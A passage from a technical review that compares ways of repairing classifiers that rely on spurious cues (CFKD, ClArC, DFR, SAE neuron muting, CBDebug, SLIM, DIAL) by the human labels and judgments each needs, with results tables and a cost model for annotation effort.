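| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
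| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and second in two. Its lead is smaller on the worst group:

| Setting | Unrepaired | Best repair with group labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 53.6% (RR-ClArC) | 88.3% |
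| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 81.0% (RR-ClArC) | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% (DFR) | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 65.4% (RR-ClArC) | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 55.8% (RR-ClArC) | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 66.1% (RR-ClArC) | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 68.7% (RR-ClArC) | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% (Group DRO) | 36.2% |
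| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% (DFR) | 66.7% |

The second column takes the best of four methods in each row, which favours it. Averaged over the nine settings, CFKD beats RR-ClArC alone by 5.1 points on average group accuracy and by 2.9 points on worst-group accuracy. Some individual gaps are too small to interpret because the worst group in CelebA Blond has 165 test images and the whole Follicles test set has about 150.

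CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell by six points. Delzer and Bender looked for a reason in the generated tissue images but could not find one, because they lacked the expertise to say what a correct counterfactual should look like.

This study does not independently confirm the 2025 results. Both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and most of the scores for the symmetric datasets are the same in both papers.

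### Four thousand judgments

Delzer and Bender credit CFKD with not relying on group labels, but they generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, and the teacher judged every one. That makes 4,000 judgments for each dataset of 1,000 images, and about 5,400 for Follicles.

Each judgment is a class label on a newly generated image, and the useful ones are disambiguating data. About 3,200 of the judgments supplied candidates for training. The other 800, on validation images, were used to calculate feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class changed. Delzer and Bender used this measure to decide when to stop training. They do not say whether they generated new counterfactuals for each possible stopping point, which would have required more judgments.

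| Input per dataset of 1,000 images | CFKD | P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class labels, on generated images | 4,000 | None | None | None |
| Group labels for fitting | None | Up to 800 | 800, to find 32 images | 800 |
| Group labels for tuning | None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Prior knowledge | What defines the class | The cue | The cue | The cue |
| One-off assets | An image generator and a teacher model | None | None | None |

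If a person needs five seconds for either task, labelling the cue on 1,000 images takes 1.4 hours and judging 4,000 counterfactuals takes 5.6 hours. Comparing two images probably takes longer than recognising a watermark, so the judging for CFKD may take more than four times as long as the labelling.

An hour of supervision also costs more when it requires a specialist. In Camelyon17, the hospital is recorded with each slide, so labelling the cue takes no extra work, but a pathologist has to judge whether a generated image shows a tumour. In Follicles, a program could measure size, but counting cell layers takes trained staff. On both medical datasets, CFKD therefore replaces labels that need no specialist with judgements that do. This makes more sense when nobody knows the cue, because then nobody can label it.

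CFKD can also keep turning human effort into minority examples after the real ones run out, an advantage that a count of labels does not capture. In a symmetric dataset, 2% of each class belongs to its minority group. If someone used the 4,000 decisions to label the cue in new images of known class, they would find about 40 examples for each minority group, five times as many as the training set contains. But the study is meant to represent fields where those extra images do not exist.

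### The teacher was a model trained on balanced data

Delzer and Bender used a second classifier, the oracle, instead of a human expert to make the 4,000 judgments. They trained it on a version of each dataset with equal numbers in every group, which is the kind of data that the repair is supposed to do without.

Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that an oracle is unsuitable for real use, because a developer with such balanced data should train the classifier on it. They used one to make large experiments practical and repeatable, which is reasonable, but the benchmark scores therefore measure CFKD with a teacher that no user would have. The 2025 paper says CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels, but it leaves out the balanced data behind CFKD's teacher.

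In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared a human teacher with an oracle on Squares, using a correlation of 0.6 instead of the 0.96 in their main experiments. The human teacher clearly improved the classifier, but the oracle did better. The 2023 paper reports similar results for human and oracle teachers on CelebA faces, with image brightness as the cue. In both cases the class was easy to see. For Follicles, where judging takes training, a person judged three rounds of 100 counterfactuals, and the paper reports only that later counterfactuals changed the cell layers instead of the size.

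The largest of these human efforts with a stated size is therefore 300 judgments. The 2025 paper describes human feedback on thousands of images as impractical, and the 2026 comparison used feedback on that many.

Two controls show that the teacher's judgments matter. A teacher that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the Squares classifier to chance, because it repeatedly gave images of one class the label of the other. In the second control, Bender and colleagues added randomly varied images from the same generator without a teacher. This raised average group accuracy by 4 points on Squares and 12 on Smiling, but not at all on the other three datasets. CFKD raised it by 43 points on Squares and 28 on Smiling.

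The quality of the generator matters as much. With the same teacher on Camelyon17, three older counterfactual generators did not improve the classifier, while the one Delzer and Bender later used raised its score from 55.3% to 78.7%.

Fewer judgments might be enough. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, gave each method at most 1,000 counterfactuals and reported

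gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

using average group accuracy. With the same generator as Delzer and Bender, the gain was 90.6% on Squares and 23.4% on CelebA Blond. Delzer and Bender's own figures for the symmetric versions work out at 88.8% and 23.4%, with four times as many counterfactuals. The CelebA figures match so closely that they may come from a single run, but the Squares result suggests that most of the 4,000 judgments added little.

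### Using the same labels in a different way

The ClArC methods can be compared more directly with the group-label methods because both received the same labels on the same images. RR-ClArC had higher average group accuracy than group DRO in eight of the nine settings and higher than DFR in seven. When a group has only eight examples, using the labels to estimate a direction seems to work better than using them to reweight the data.

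The comparison still puts DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender fitted its last layer on 32 training images, eight from each group. In most settings, the classifier already got all 32 right, so the retraining had almost nothing to correct. They acknowledge that images held out from the first stage would probably have helped, but reserving some would have left every method with a weaker starting classifier. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the classifier got only 81.6% of them right before retraining, DFR came second only to CFKD.

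Unlike in Kirichenko and colleagues' use of DFR, the networks also started from random weights instead of ImageNet training, and the last layer had no penalty on its weights. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the beginning but was used here to correct one that had already memorised the minority examples. Results also varied a good deal between papers that used the same method and dataset. DFR raised accuracy on symmetric Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 63.2% in the 2026 study and from 55.3% to 71.9% in the 2025 one.

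The ClArC methods also had many more settings to choose from. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender searched over 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the direction, two ways of computing it and three ways of summarising the activations. Trying every combination takes 156 runs. RR-ClArC also requires choosing the strength and form of the penalty. For group DRO they tried five values of one setting, and for CFKD they mostly kept the defaults.

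The validation sets were too small for searches of this size. With two validation images in a minority group, one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. In a symmetric dataset, a setting that gets each minority image right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so about ten of 156 such settings would look perfect on both minority groups by luck.

The selected settings were not always the best. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy for P-ClArC was highest when the projection came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the selected setting and would have scored 81.1% with the other way of computing the direction.

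None of this is evidence that inspecting features reduces the need for labels. Nobody interprets anything in P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, and both need the cue to be known and labelled.

### Labels from clusters of heatmaps

Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels with less annotation. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) starts by computing, for every image, a map of how much each part of the image or each internal unit contributed to the classifier's decision. It then measures how similar two maps are, for example with

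s = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²)

where h₁ and h₂ are the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A clustering method uses these similarities to place images with similar maps close together. If the classifier used the watermark for some faces and the mouth for others, the two kinds should form separate clusters. A person looks at a few images from each cluster, decides what they have in common, and labels the whole cluster at once.

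In principle this takes a handful of decisions instead of 1,000, but automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. Delzer and Bender plotted the images in two dimensions under many different settings, compared the plots and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They do not report how long this took. They also knew what the cue was, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same clusters.

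The table below shows how many images they assigned to each minority group and how many of those assignments were correct. Each of these groups actually has 10 images across the training and validation sets.

| Setting | Images assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 82% |
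| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | |
| Blond, both versions | No usable labels | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Usable for one class only | |

In Smiling, 24 of the 30 images in one group did not belong there. In Follicles, 76% and 63% of the assignments to the two smaller groups were correct, but the group sizes given with these figures do not match those given for the dataset.

Repairs usually did worse with these labels than with true ones. RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is below the unrepaired classifier. The drop on Smiling probably came from choosing the wrong version of the repair rather than from the direction itself. Among the 20 versions with the highest validation scores, one did about as well on the test set as the best version with true labels, but a worse one scored highest on the mislabelled validation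 images.

Some of the failures may have revealed real cues that the classifier had learned. In Camelyon17, images with a black bar across part of the tissue clustered together, and by chance the bar occurred in only one class. In CelebA Blond, the images clustered by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether the classifier had learned either cue.

### One judgment for each direction

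Bender and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of judgments directly. Their method, DiDAE, represents an image as a vector in a pretrained vision model, moves the vector along one direction from a fixed list, and turns the result back into an image. Because all the counterfactuals along a direction should change the same thing, a teacher can look at one sheet of before-and-after pairs and judge the direction once.

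With Q directions, M classifiers to repair and J counterfactuals per direction for each classifier, judging every image takes Q·M·J decisions, while judging directions takes Q. For two directions, five classifiers and 500 counterfactuals, judging directions takes 2 decisions instead of 5,000.

On Squares, the gain was 79.2% when an oracle judged each image separately and 80.1% when the researchers judged whole directions. On CelebA Blond, the gain fell from 32.7% with separate judgments to 20.9% with whole directions. The directions were less clean on CelebA Blond, and judging a whole direction means keeping or discarding every image along it, including those where the edit changed the wrong thing.

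The method needs few decisions because the researchers had already used other labels. For CelebA, the list had two directions, which the researchers had fitted to the dataset's labels for blond hair and sex. For Squares, they had trained the underlying vision model to predict the brightness of the background. The paper describes the Squares repair as working without group labels, but the list of directions already contained information about the cue.

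Another experiment avoids this problem by taking its directions from a public SAE with 6,144 features. The researchers fit a sparse linear model to find the features that best predict a classifier's output. They then alter each of these features in real images and rank them by how often the change flips the classifier's answer. The first author judged the highest-ranked directions, four for a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars and five for one that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats.

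These are feature judgments like those in SHIFT, but this judge saw how a picture changed when the feature changed, whereas the judge in SHIFT read passages. Seeing the change can correct a misleading automatic name. A feature named "tracks" stood for a view straight down a railway line, and one named "bin" changed the body of the car, so it was relevant to the class.

After training on counterfactuals for the track feature, average group accuracy on the rail cars rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. One group has only 28 test images, so getting one more of them right would add 0.9 points to the average. The improvement for fireboats was larger, from 95.5% to 98.1%, but the researchers had created that cue themselves by keeping only the training fireboats that activated the SAE's water-jet feature and only the lifeboats that did not. The list was therefore certain to contain a feature that matched the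 cue.

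## Choosing features with a few labelled examples or comments on concepts

Choosing SAE features with 4,000 labelled examples, as Karvonen and colleagues did, saves no labelling compared with retraining the classifier. Choosing them with a few dozen could save labelling, and some recent papers report that a few dozen are enough. Other papers replace the labels with a person's comments on a model's concepts or on which part of an image the model uses.

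### Muting the neurons that track the cue

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, train an SAE on the activations of an image classifier's second-to-last layer. Someone marks whether each image in a small sample contains the cue. For each SAE neuron i, the method then computes the correlation

ρᵢ = cov(aᵢ, s) / (σ(aᵢ) σ(s))

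Here aᵢ lists the neuron's activity on the labelled images, s is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for the others, and σ is a standard deviation. The method zeroes the 1% of neurons with the highest correlations, rebuilds the activations from the remaining neurons and passes the result to the classifier's original last layer. Nobody interprets the neurons, and the classifier's weights stay the same.

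Ahsan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Half of the benign lesions in their ISIC data appear with a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones. The smallest labelled sample had 50 images from a single class, 25 with the cue and 25 without. One class can be enough because, when every lesion is benign, a neuron that detects malignancy won't correlate with the presence of a bandage. This assumes that the network represents bandages the same way in both classes.

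These are the worst-group accuracies for two standard image networks, the older AlexNet and ResNet-50. The columns with 100 and 800 labels use equal numbers from all four groups:

| Dataset and network | Unrepaired | SAE, 50 labels | SAE, 100 labels | DFR, 100 labels | SAE, 800 labels | DFR, 800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
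| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

With ResNet-50, 50 labels did almost as well as 800. This makes sense if a few neurons clearly encode the cue, because a small sample is then enough to find them. DFR has to fit a weight for each of 2,048 numbers, and with 100 labels on ISIC it did worse than the unrepaired classifier. But with AlexNet on Waterbirds, DFR did better at every sample size.

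Counting only the labels used understates how much work the single-class labels save. An annotator who looks at benign lesions would find 25 with a bandage and 25 without after checking little more than 50. DFR also needs malignant lesions with bandages, and at the training set's proportions, finding 25 of them would mean checking about 5,000 malignant images. On Waterbirds this advantage mostly disappears, since finding 25 waterbirds on land takes about 500 labels unless the images come from a balanced set. The ClArC methods can also estimate a cue's direction within a single class, although Ahsan and colleagues believe they are the first to repair a classifier with labels from only some of the groups.

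Ahsan and colleagues' comparison may underestimate DFR. In their tests, DFR scored 83.4% on Waterbirds with 200 images per group, while Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% with at most 133 per group. Part of the gap comes from a weaker starting classifier (67.9% compared with 74.9%). Ahsan and colleagues also do not say how they set DFR's penalty, which matters most when there are few examples. They tested on only 100 images per group, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and the five-point lead over DFR on Waterbirds is not much larger than that.

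### How many neurons to mute

Ahsan and colleagues had a balanced validation set with 800 group labels. To find the best number of neurons to mute, they plotted worst-group accuracy, which also requires group labels, against the percentage muted. Accuracy rose sharply and then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of the neurons. They conclude that a user would not need a validation set to choose the percentage.

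That is reasonable for a new dataset that behaves the same way, but checking whether it does requires group labels. The evidence that 1% is a safe choice therefore came from more labels than the 50 in the headline result.

The long plateau also makes it less clear what the correlations contribute. If muting most of the SAE does no harm, many of its neurons are probably inactive or redundant, and the ranking only has to put the important cue neurons somewhere near the top. The paper does not report the effect of muting a random 1%, which would have been a useful control.

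### Turning comments on concepts into weights

Concept bottleneck models, like the probing method compared with SHIFT, classify an input using only its scores on a list of understandable concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), a user marks the concepts that should not affect the answer. The paper's method, CBDebug, converts these marks into a weight for every training example.

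Six computer science students each reviewed two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM, on Waterbirds and MetaShift, making one yes-or-no decision per concept. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors. A trained PIP-Net has roughly 100 to 200 concepts, each a set of similar image patches. A trained Post-hoc CBM has roughly 10 to 30, each a word or phrase such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

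CBDebug records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts. It then makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the concepts and the classes, and trains a small classifier to tell the two copies apart. An example's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the estimated probability that the example came from the shuffled copy. Waterbirds on land are much more common after shuffling, so they receive high weights.

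With perfect background labels, the weight for a group would be the number of images expected if bird and background were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For waterbirds on land, this is (1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795) / 56, or 14.7. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that resulted from one user's comments:

| Group | Weight from true labels | Weight from comments |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.8 | 1.1 |
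| Landbirds on water | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The comments moved the weights of every group in the right direction, except for a small error on landbirds on land, but they didn't move them far enough. After weighting, about 61% of waterbirds and 12% of landbirds are on water, whereas weighting with the true labels would make the two shares equal. CBDebug reduces the remaining correlation by editing images that have low weights. For example, it blends a picture of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water and keeps the label.

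### Deleting the concepts or retraining without them

These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over the six users for every row except the original models:

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Delete marked concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
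| Delete, then retrain | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 26%" is the rise of 26 percentage points in the third column, from 25.8% to 51.9%. Even after this gain, the model is about as accurate on its worst group as a coin toss. The results also varied by 16 points between sessions, and the weights alone did slightly better. PIP-Net's gain on Waterbirds is smaller, at 7.5 points, but its final accuracy is more useful.

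Simply deleting the concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 concepts and few relevant ones were left. Ordinary retraining after deletion let the cue return. On Waterbirds, the model replaced "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo", which the user had not marked because the model had not been relying on them. A second review could catch these but would require more judgments. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds.

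The two users who reviewed the same PIP-Net model agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. On Post-hoc CBM, agreement was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Enouen and Galhotra do not explain how they calculated these figures, but the difference suggests that people judge example patches more consistently than isolated words.

GPT-3.5, an older language model, also judged Post-hoc CBM's concepts. With its judgments, CBDebug reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, close to the results with human users. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Deleting the concepts that GPT-3.5 marked, without CBDebug, left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 2.5%. GPT-3.5 marked more concepts than the students did, so deleting them probably left the model with even less useful information.

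Both the human and automated judges had help identifying spurious concepts. GPT-3.5 was prompted to treat anything other than a physical attribute of the object as spurious, with background scenery as an example. The students' instructions described a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Enouen and Galhotra had also added likely cues such as "beach", "forest" and "bamboo" to Post-hoc CBM's list, along with bird attributes from an existing dataset. Users could not have marked a cue if the list had no word for it.

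### Judging where the model looks

*SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives people an easier task. They see an image with a heat map of the region that most influenced the model's answer, and they say whether that region is part of the object. They need to recognise the object but don't have to name the cue.

SLIM (spuriousness mitigation with minimal human annotations) begins with a classifier trained in the ordinary way. SLIM then groups images with similar contents and heat maps. A person annotates one typical image from each group, and an algorithm spreads these annotations to neighbouring images. SLIM discards images where the heat map probably falls on the wrong region, and separates the features inside the highlighted region from those outside it. From the remaining images, it selects a small set in which each kind of object appears against varied surroundings, and retrains on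 that set.

One version of SLIM retrains the network on selected training images. The other refits only the last layer, as DFR does, on selected validation images. Xuan and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Labels used on Waterbirds | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 56.7% |
| SLIM, training images | 120 attention labels | 89.1% | 89.4% | 79.1% |
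| SLIM, validation images | 40 attention labels | 91.0% | 89.4% | 74.0% |
| DFR | 1,199 group labels | 89.6% | 87.3% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 5,994 group labels | 89.9% | 88.9% | 66.8% |

SLIM therefore matches or beats the group-label methods with a small fraction of the labels. Its lead over DFR on Waterbirds depends on which DFR result one uses, and *SAGE* (2026) still lists the original 92.9%. The version of SLIM that uses validation images also benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set. It reached 89.2% with 25 attention labels but only 78.9% with ten, and the ten-label result varied by almost nine points between runs. The version that uses training images had no balanced set and fell from 89.1% to 78.2% when Xuan and colleagues halved its 120 labels.

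Xuan and colleagues also timed the work, with 60 crowdworkers for each task. On Waterbirds, judging a heat map took 4.5 seconds and labelling a background took 4.9. At that pace, one person could provide 40 attention labels or about 37 background labels in three minutes. If the annotator split the background labels evenly between the two classes of validation images, DFR would have about nine images per group. Xuan and colleagues did not test DFR with so few. SLIM has a much clearer advantage on the training images, where the time for 120 attention labels would cover about 110 background labels. Even if all of those went to waterbirds, only five or six would show a bird on land.

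SLIM may have needed more information than the attention labels. On Waterbirds, the version with training images scored 89.1% when it retrained on 10% of the training set, but 82.4% with 5% and 82.3% with 12%. The main result uses 10%, which a user without group labels could choose only by luck. Xuan and colleagues say their settings follow earlier methods, several of which tune on group-labelled validation data, but they do not say which data guided this choice.

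SLIM also relies on the cue occupying a separate region of the image. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it misses cues such as colour and lighting. On ISIC, they needed domain experts to judge the heat maps, so those labels cost more than the bird labels.

### DIAL and its claim to need no supervision

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) describes DIAL as requiring "no auxiliary data or external supervision". DIAL repairs the classifications CLIP makes by comparing images with descriptions such as "a photo of a landbird". It trains no classifier and receives no labels for those images.

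The user gives DIAL the name of the cue, which for CelebA means the words "male" and "female". CLIP uses those words to sort the images by whether they show the attribute. DIAL then scores each SAE feature almost as Karvonen and colleagues did with their gender probe, but it uses CLIP's sorting in place of cue labels and CLIP's vector for the attribute's name in place of the probe's weights. It selects the features with the largest scores and partly removes their directions from an image's vector, much as CAFT removes unwanted directions. DIAL applies this removal only to suspect images, those whose nearest class average or nearest neighbours disagree with CLIP's prediction.

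A variant called DIAL+ does not need the name. It finds features whose removal changes CLIP's answer, and treats the ones that do this most often among the suspect images as spurious. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of what naming the cue is worth:

| Worst-group accuracy | Unrepaired | DIAL+, cue not named | DIAL, cue named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, smaller CLIP | 41.4% | 42.3% | 52.8% |
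| Waterbirds, larger CLIP | 31.9% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| CelebA, smaller CLIP | 78.9% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| CelebA, larger CLIP | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| ISIC | 42.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |

On Waterbirds with the smaller model, almost all of the gain comes from naming the cue. In the other rows, most of the gain comes from the assumption about suspect images. If those images were unusual for some other reason, DIAL+ could remove features needed for classification.

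Other inputs come from earlier work. CLIP learned to recognise "male" from captioned images, and the SAEs were trained separately on millions of images. DIAL chooses its settings without labels by looking for values that leave the images equally similar to both names of the cue. However, Yalavarthi and colleagues searched different ranges of values for different datasets and models, and do not say how they chose each range. DIAL ended up removing a fraction of 0.1 of the total feature score on ISIC and 0.75 on Waterbirds with the smaller model.

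On Waterbirds, TIE, a method that does receive cue labels for the images, reached 71.4% with the smaller model and 78.8% with the larger one, well above DIAL. On CelebA, DIAL was slightly ahead. Ideal Words, which only combines the names of the class and the cue in text prompts, also beat DIAL on Waterbirds with the smaller model, at 60.3%. A user who can name the cue may not need an SAE. Similarly, deleting gendered words worked as well as SHIFT.

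### The fewest labels that have worked

Once the other settings are in place, SLIM makes a large repair on Waterbirds with only 25 attention labels, and Ahsan and colleagues do so with 50 cue labels from one class. In both papers, however, group labels may have helped to choose those settings.

Only Ahsan and colleagues gave DFR the same small number of labels per group as their own method. With 25 per group, their method beat DFR in three of four cases. Xuan and colleagues compared SLIM with DFR on the full validation set, and the CBDebug and DIAL papers include no comparison with DFR. The omission matters for CBDebug because reviewing concepts may be slow. Moayeri and colleagues' crowdworkers needed 45 seconds per neuron. At that rate, reviewing 150 concepts would take almost two hours, enough time to label about 1,400 backgrounds, which is more than the 1,199 DFR used. A student who clicks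 through patches without writing reasons would be faster, but Enouen and Galhotra do not report times.

DFR may also be the wrong way to use a very small sample. *SpurCon* (2026) uses ten labelled images from each group to estimate the cue on all the others. Its estimates rank a random image with the cue above one without it 95.4% of the time on Waterbirds and 80.9% on ISIC. Methods that need group labels on the whole training set could then use these estimates. The count of 40 labels on Waterbirds excludes the work of finding the images to label. At the training set's proportions, finding ten waterbirds on land means checking about 200 waterbirds.

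A method that uses a few labels also has to beat methods that use none. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed perturbation to each training image after ordinary training. Predictions mostly stay the same for images that fit the spurious correlation, because those images share a rule, but flip easily for the exceptions, which the network has memorised one by one. Rebalancing the training data with the images identified this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels at any stage. Using true group labels gave 85.8%, five points more.

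## How to budget a fair comparison

The table lists what people contributed to one repair from each of the seven cases. It leaves out the classifier's own network and any training that network had before the repair.

| Repair | Labels to fit weights or choose features | Labels for tuning | Judgments | Cue named in advance | One-off assets | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues | 1,199 group labels | The same labels | None | Yes | None | Not reported |
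| SHIFT on Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues | None | None | 67 features | Yes | 19 SAEs | Not reported |
| Word deletion, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* | None | Reason for the choice of layer not reported | None | Yes | None | Not reported |
| SHIFT with a gender probe, Karvonen and colleagues | 4,000 gender labels | Not applicable to a benchmark | None | Yes | SAEs | Not reported |
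| Spuriosity rankings, Moayeri and colleagues | None | None | 25,000, on 5,000 pairs of class and neuron | No | Adversarially trained network | About 45 seconds per judgment |
| CFKD on 1,000 images, Delzer and Bender | None beyond the judgments | None beyond the judgments | 4,000 generated images | No | Image generator, teacher trained on balanced data | None, because a model judged |
| Muting SAE neurons, Ahsan and colleagues | 50 cue labels | 800 group labels behind the advice on how many to mute | None | Yes | SAE | Not reported |

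Only the row on spuriosity rankings has enough detail to calculate the time per judgment. Xuan and colleagues, whose attention labels belong with the last case, also timed their annotators. For the other repairs, readers can compare the number of judgments or labels but not the effort, and one feature judgment may take as long as ten group labels.

### Turning counts into a cost

Putting these inputs on one scale takes a time and a wage for each kind:

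C = Σₖ nₖ tₖ wₖ + Σⱼ Fⱼ/Rⱼ

Here nₖ is the number of units of input k, such as group labels or feature judgments, tₖ is the hours one unit takes, and wₖ is the hourly wage of the person who supplies it. Fⱼ is the price of one-off asset j, and Rⱼ is the number of repairs that share it.

Crowdworkers who judged neurons averaged 45 seconds per neuron and $8 an hour. At those rates, judging the 67 features in SHIFT would cost 67 × 0.0125 hours × $8 = $6.70. If training the SAEs cost $300 (an invented figure), a team would pay $306.70 to repair one classifier, or $9.70 each to repair a hundred with the same SAEs.

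Most of that $300 would go on computing, whereas most of the price of a set of bird masks is for labour. A comparison of human supervision should therefore split each F into labour and computing, and total the two separately. A developer still has to pay for both, and *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* suggests that SHIFT should show improvements large enough to justify the extra cost and complexity of SAEs.

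Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews software that people teach by correcting its outlines of objects in images. Researchers often report the effort this takes as a number of marks or clicks. Sporring recommends stating the unit of effort and counting inspection and navigation as well, since a person who looks at an image and changes nothing has still spent time on it. In one annotation study in the review, people took about four seconds over rounds in which they clicked nothing, and they finished rounds with four clicks faster than rounds with three. By the same reasoning, n for SHIFT is the 67 features that the judges read, not the 55 they ablated.

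### A break-even between inspecting and labelling

Suppose that a classifier has two classes, each with one minority group that makes up a share q of the class. The developer can inspect 67 features, which takes about 50 minutes at 45 seconds each. Alternatively, the developer can look through examples of known class and label the cue until each minority group has m members. Finding m members of a rare group takes m/q labels on average, so at t seconds per label the search takes

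T = 2mt/q

A reasonable value for m is 25, the smallest number per group at which Ahsan and colleagues tested DFR. For t, the table below uses 2 to 10 seconds. The middle of that range is close to the 4.9 seconds that Xuan and colleagues measured for labelling a Waterbirds background. Nobody seems to have timed people labelling the gender in a biography.

| Seconds per label | Minority share 10% | Minority share 1% | No minority examples |
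|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Impossible |
| 5 | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours | Impossible |
| 10 | 83 minutes | 13.9 hours | Impossible |

When the minority share is 10%, labelling is quicker than the 50-minute inspection unless each label takes more than about six seconds. At 1%, inspection is quicker at every labelling speed in the range. With five-second labels, the two methods take equally long when the minority share is 8.3%.

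The last column rules out other methods as well as DFR. Delzer and Bender point out that group DRO and DFR need examples from every group, and that the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains images both with and without the cue. But a developer who cannot find a minority example may be able to make one. Writing 50 short biographies of male nurses and female professors at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, and swapping gendered words automatically would be quicker. Inspection is therefore the sole option in the last column only if the missing examples are also hard to write, generate or collect.

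These times don't measure how well the two repairs would work. With 25 examples per group, DFR worked well on some of Ahsan and colleagues' classifiers and made one of them worse. Labelling also gives the developer 50 minority examples for checking a repair, which someone who has only read features would lack.

### Assumptions that change the answer

The next table shows what the same example costs in dollars when each label takes five seconds, and changes one or two assumptions at a time. The $50 wage is an assumption because none of the papers reports what an expert judge costs.

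| Assumptions | Inspection | Labelling, 10% share | Labelling, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns $8 an hour, one judge per feature | $7 | $6 | $56 |
| Five judges per feature | $34 | $6 | $56 |
| Five minutes per feature | $45 | $6 | $56 |
| A researcher on $50 an hour inspects | $42 | $6 | $56 |
| Five such researchers inspect | $209 | $6 | $56 |
| A specialist on $50 an hour labels | $7 | $35 | $347 |
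| Ten examples per group are enough | $7 | $2 | $22 |

At a 10% minority share, labelling costs less than inspection in every row except the one where labelling needs a specialist. When the share is 1%, inspection costs less in every row except the one with five researchers. Combining changes can also reverse the result, as at 1% when a researcher does the inspecting and ten examples per group are enough, which makes labelling cheaper.

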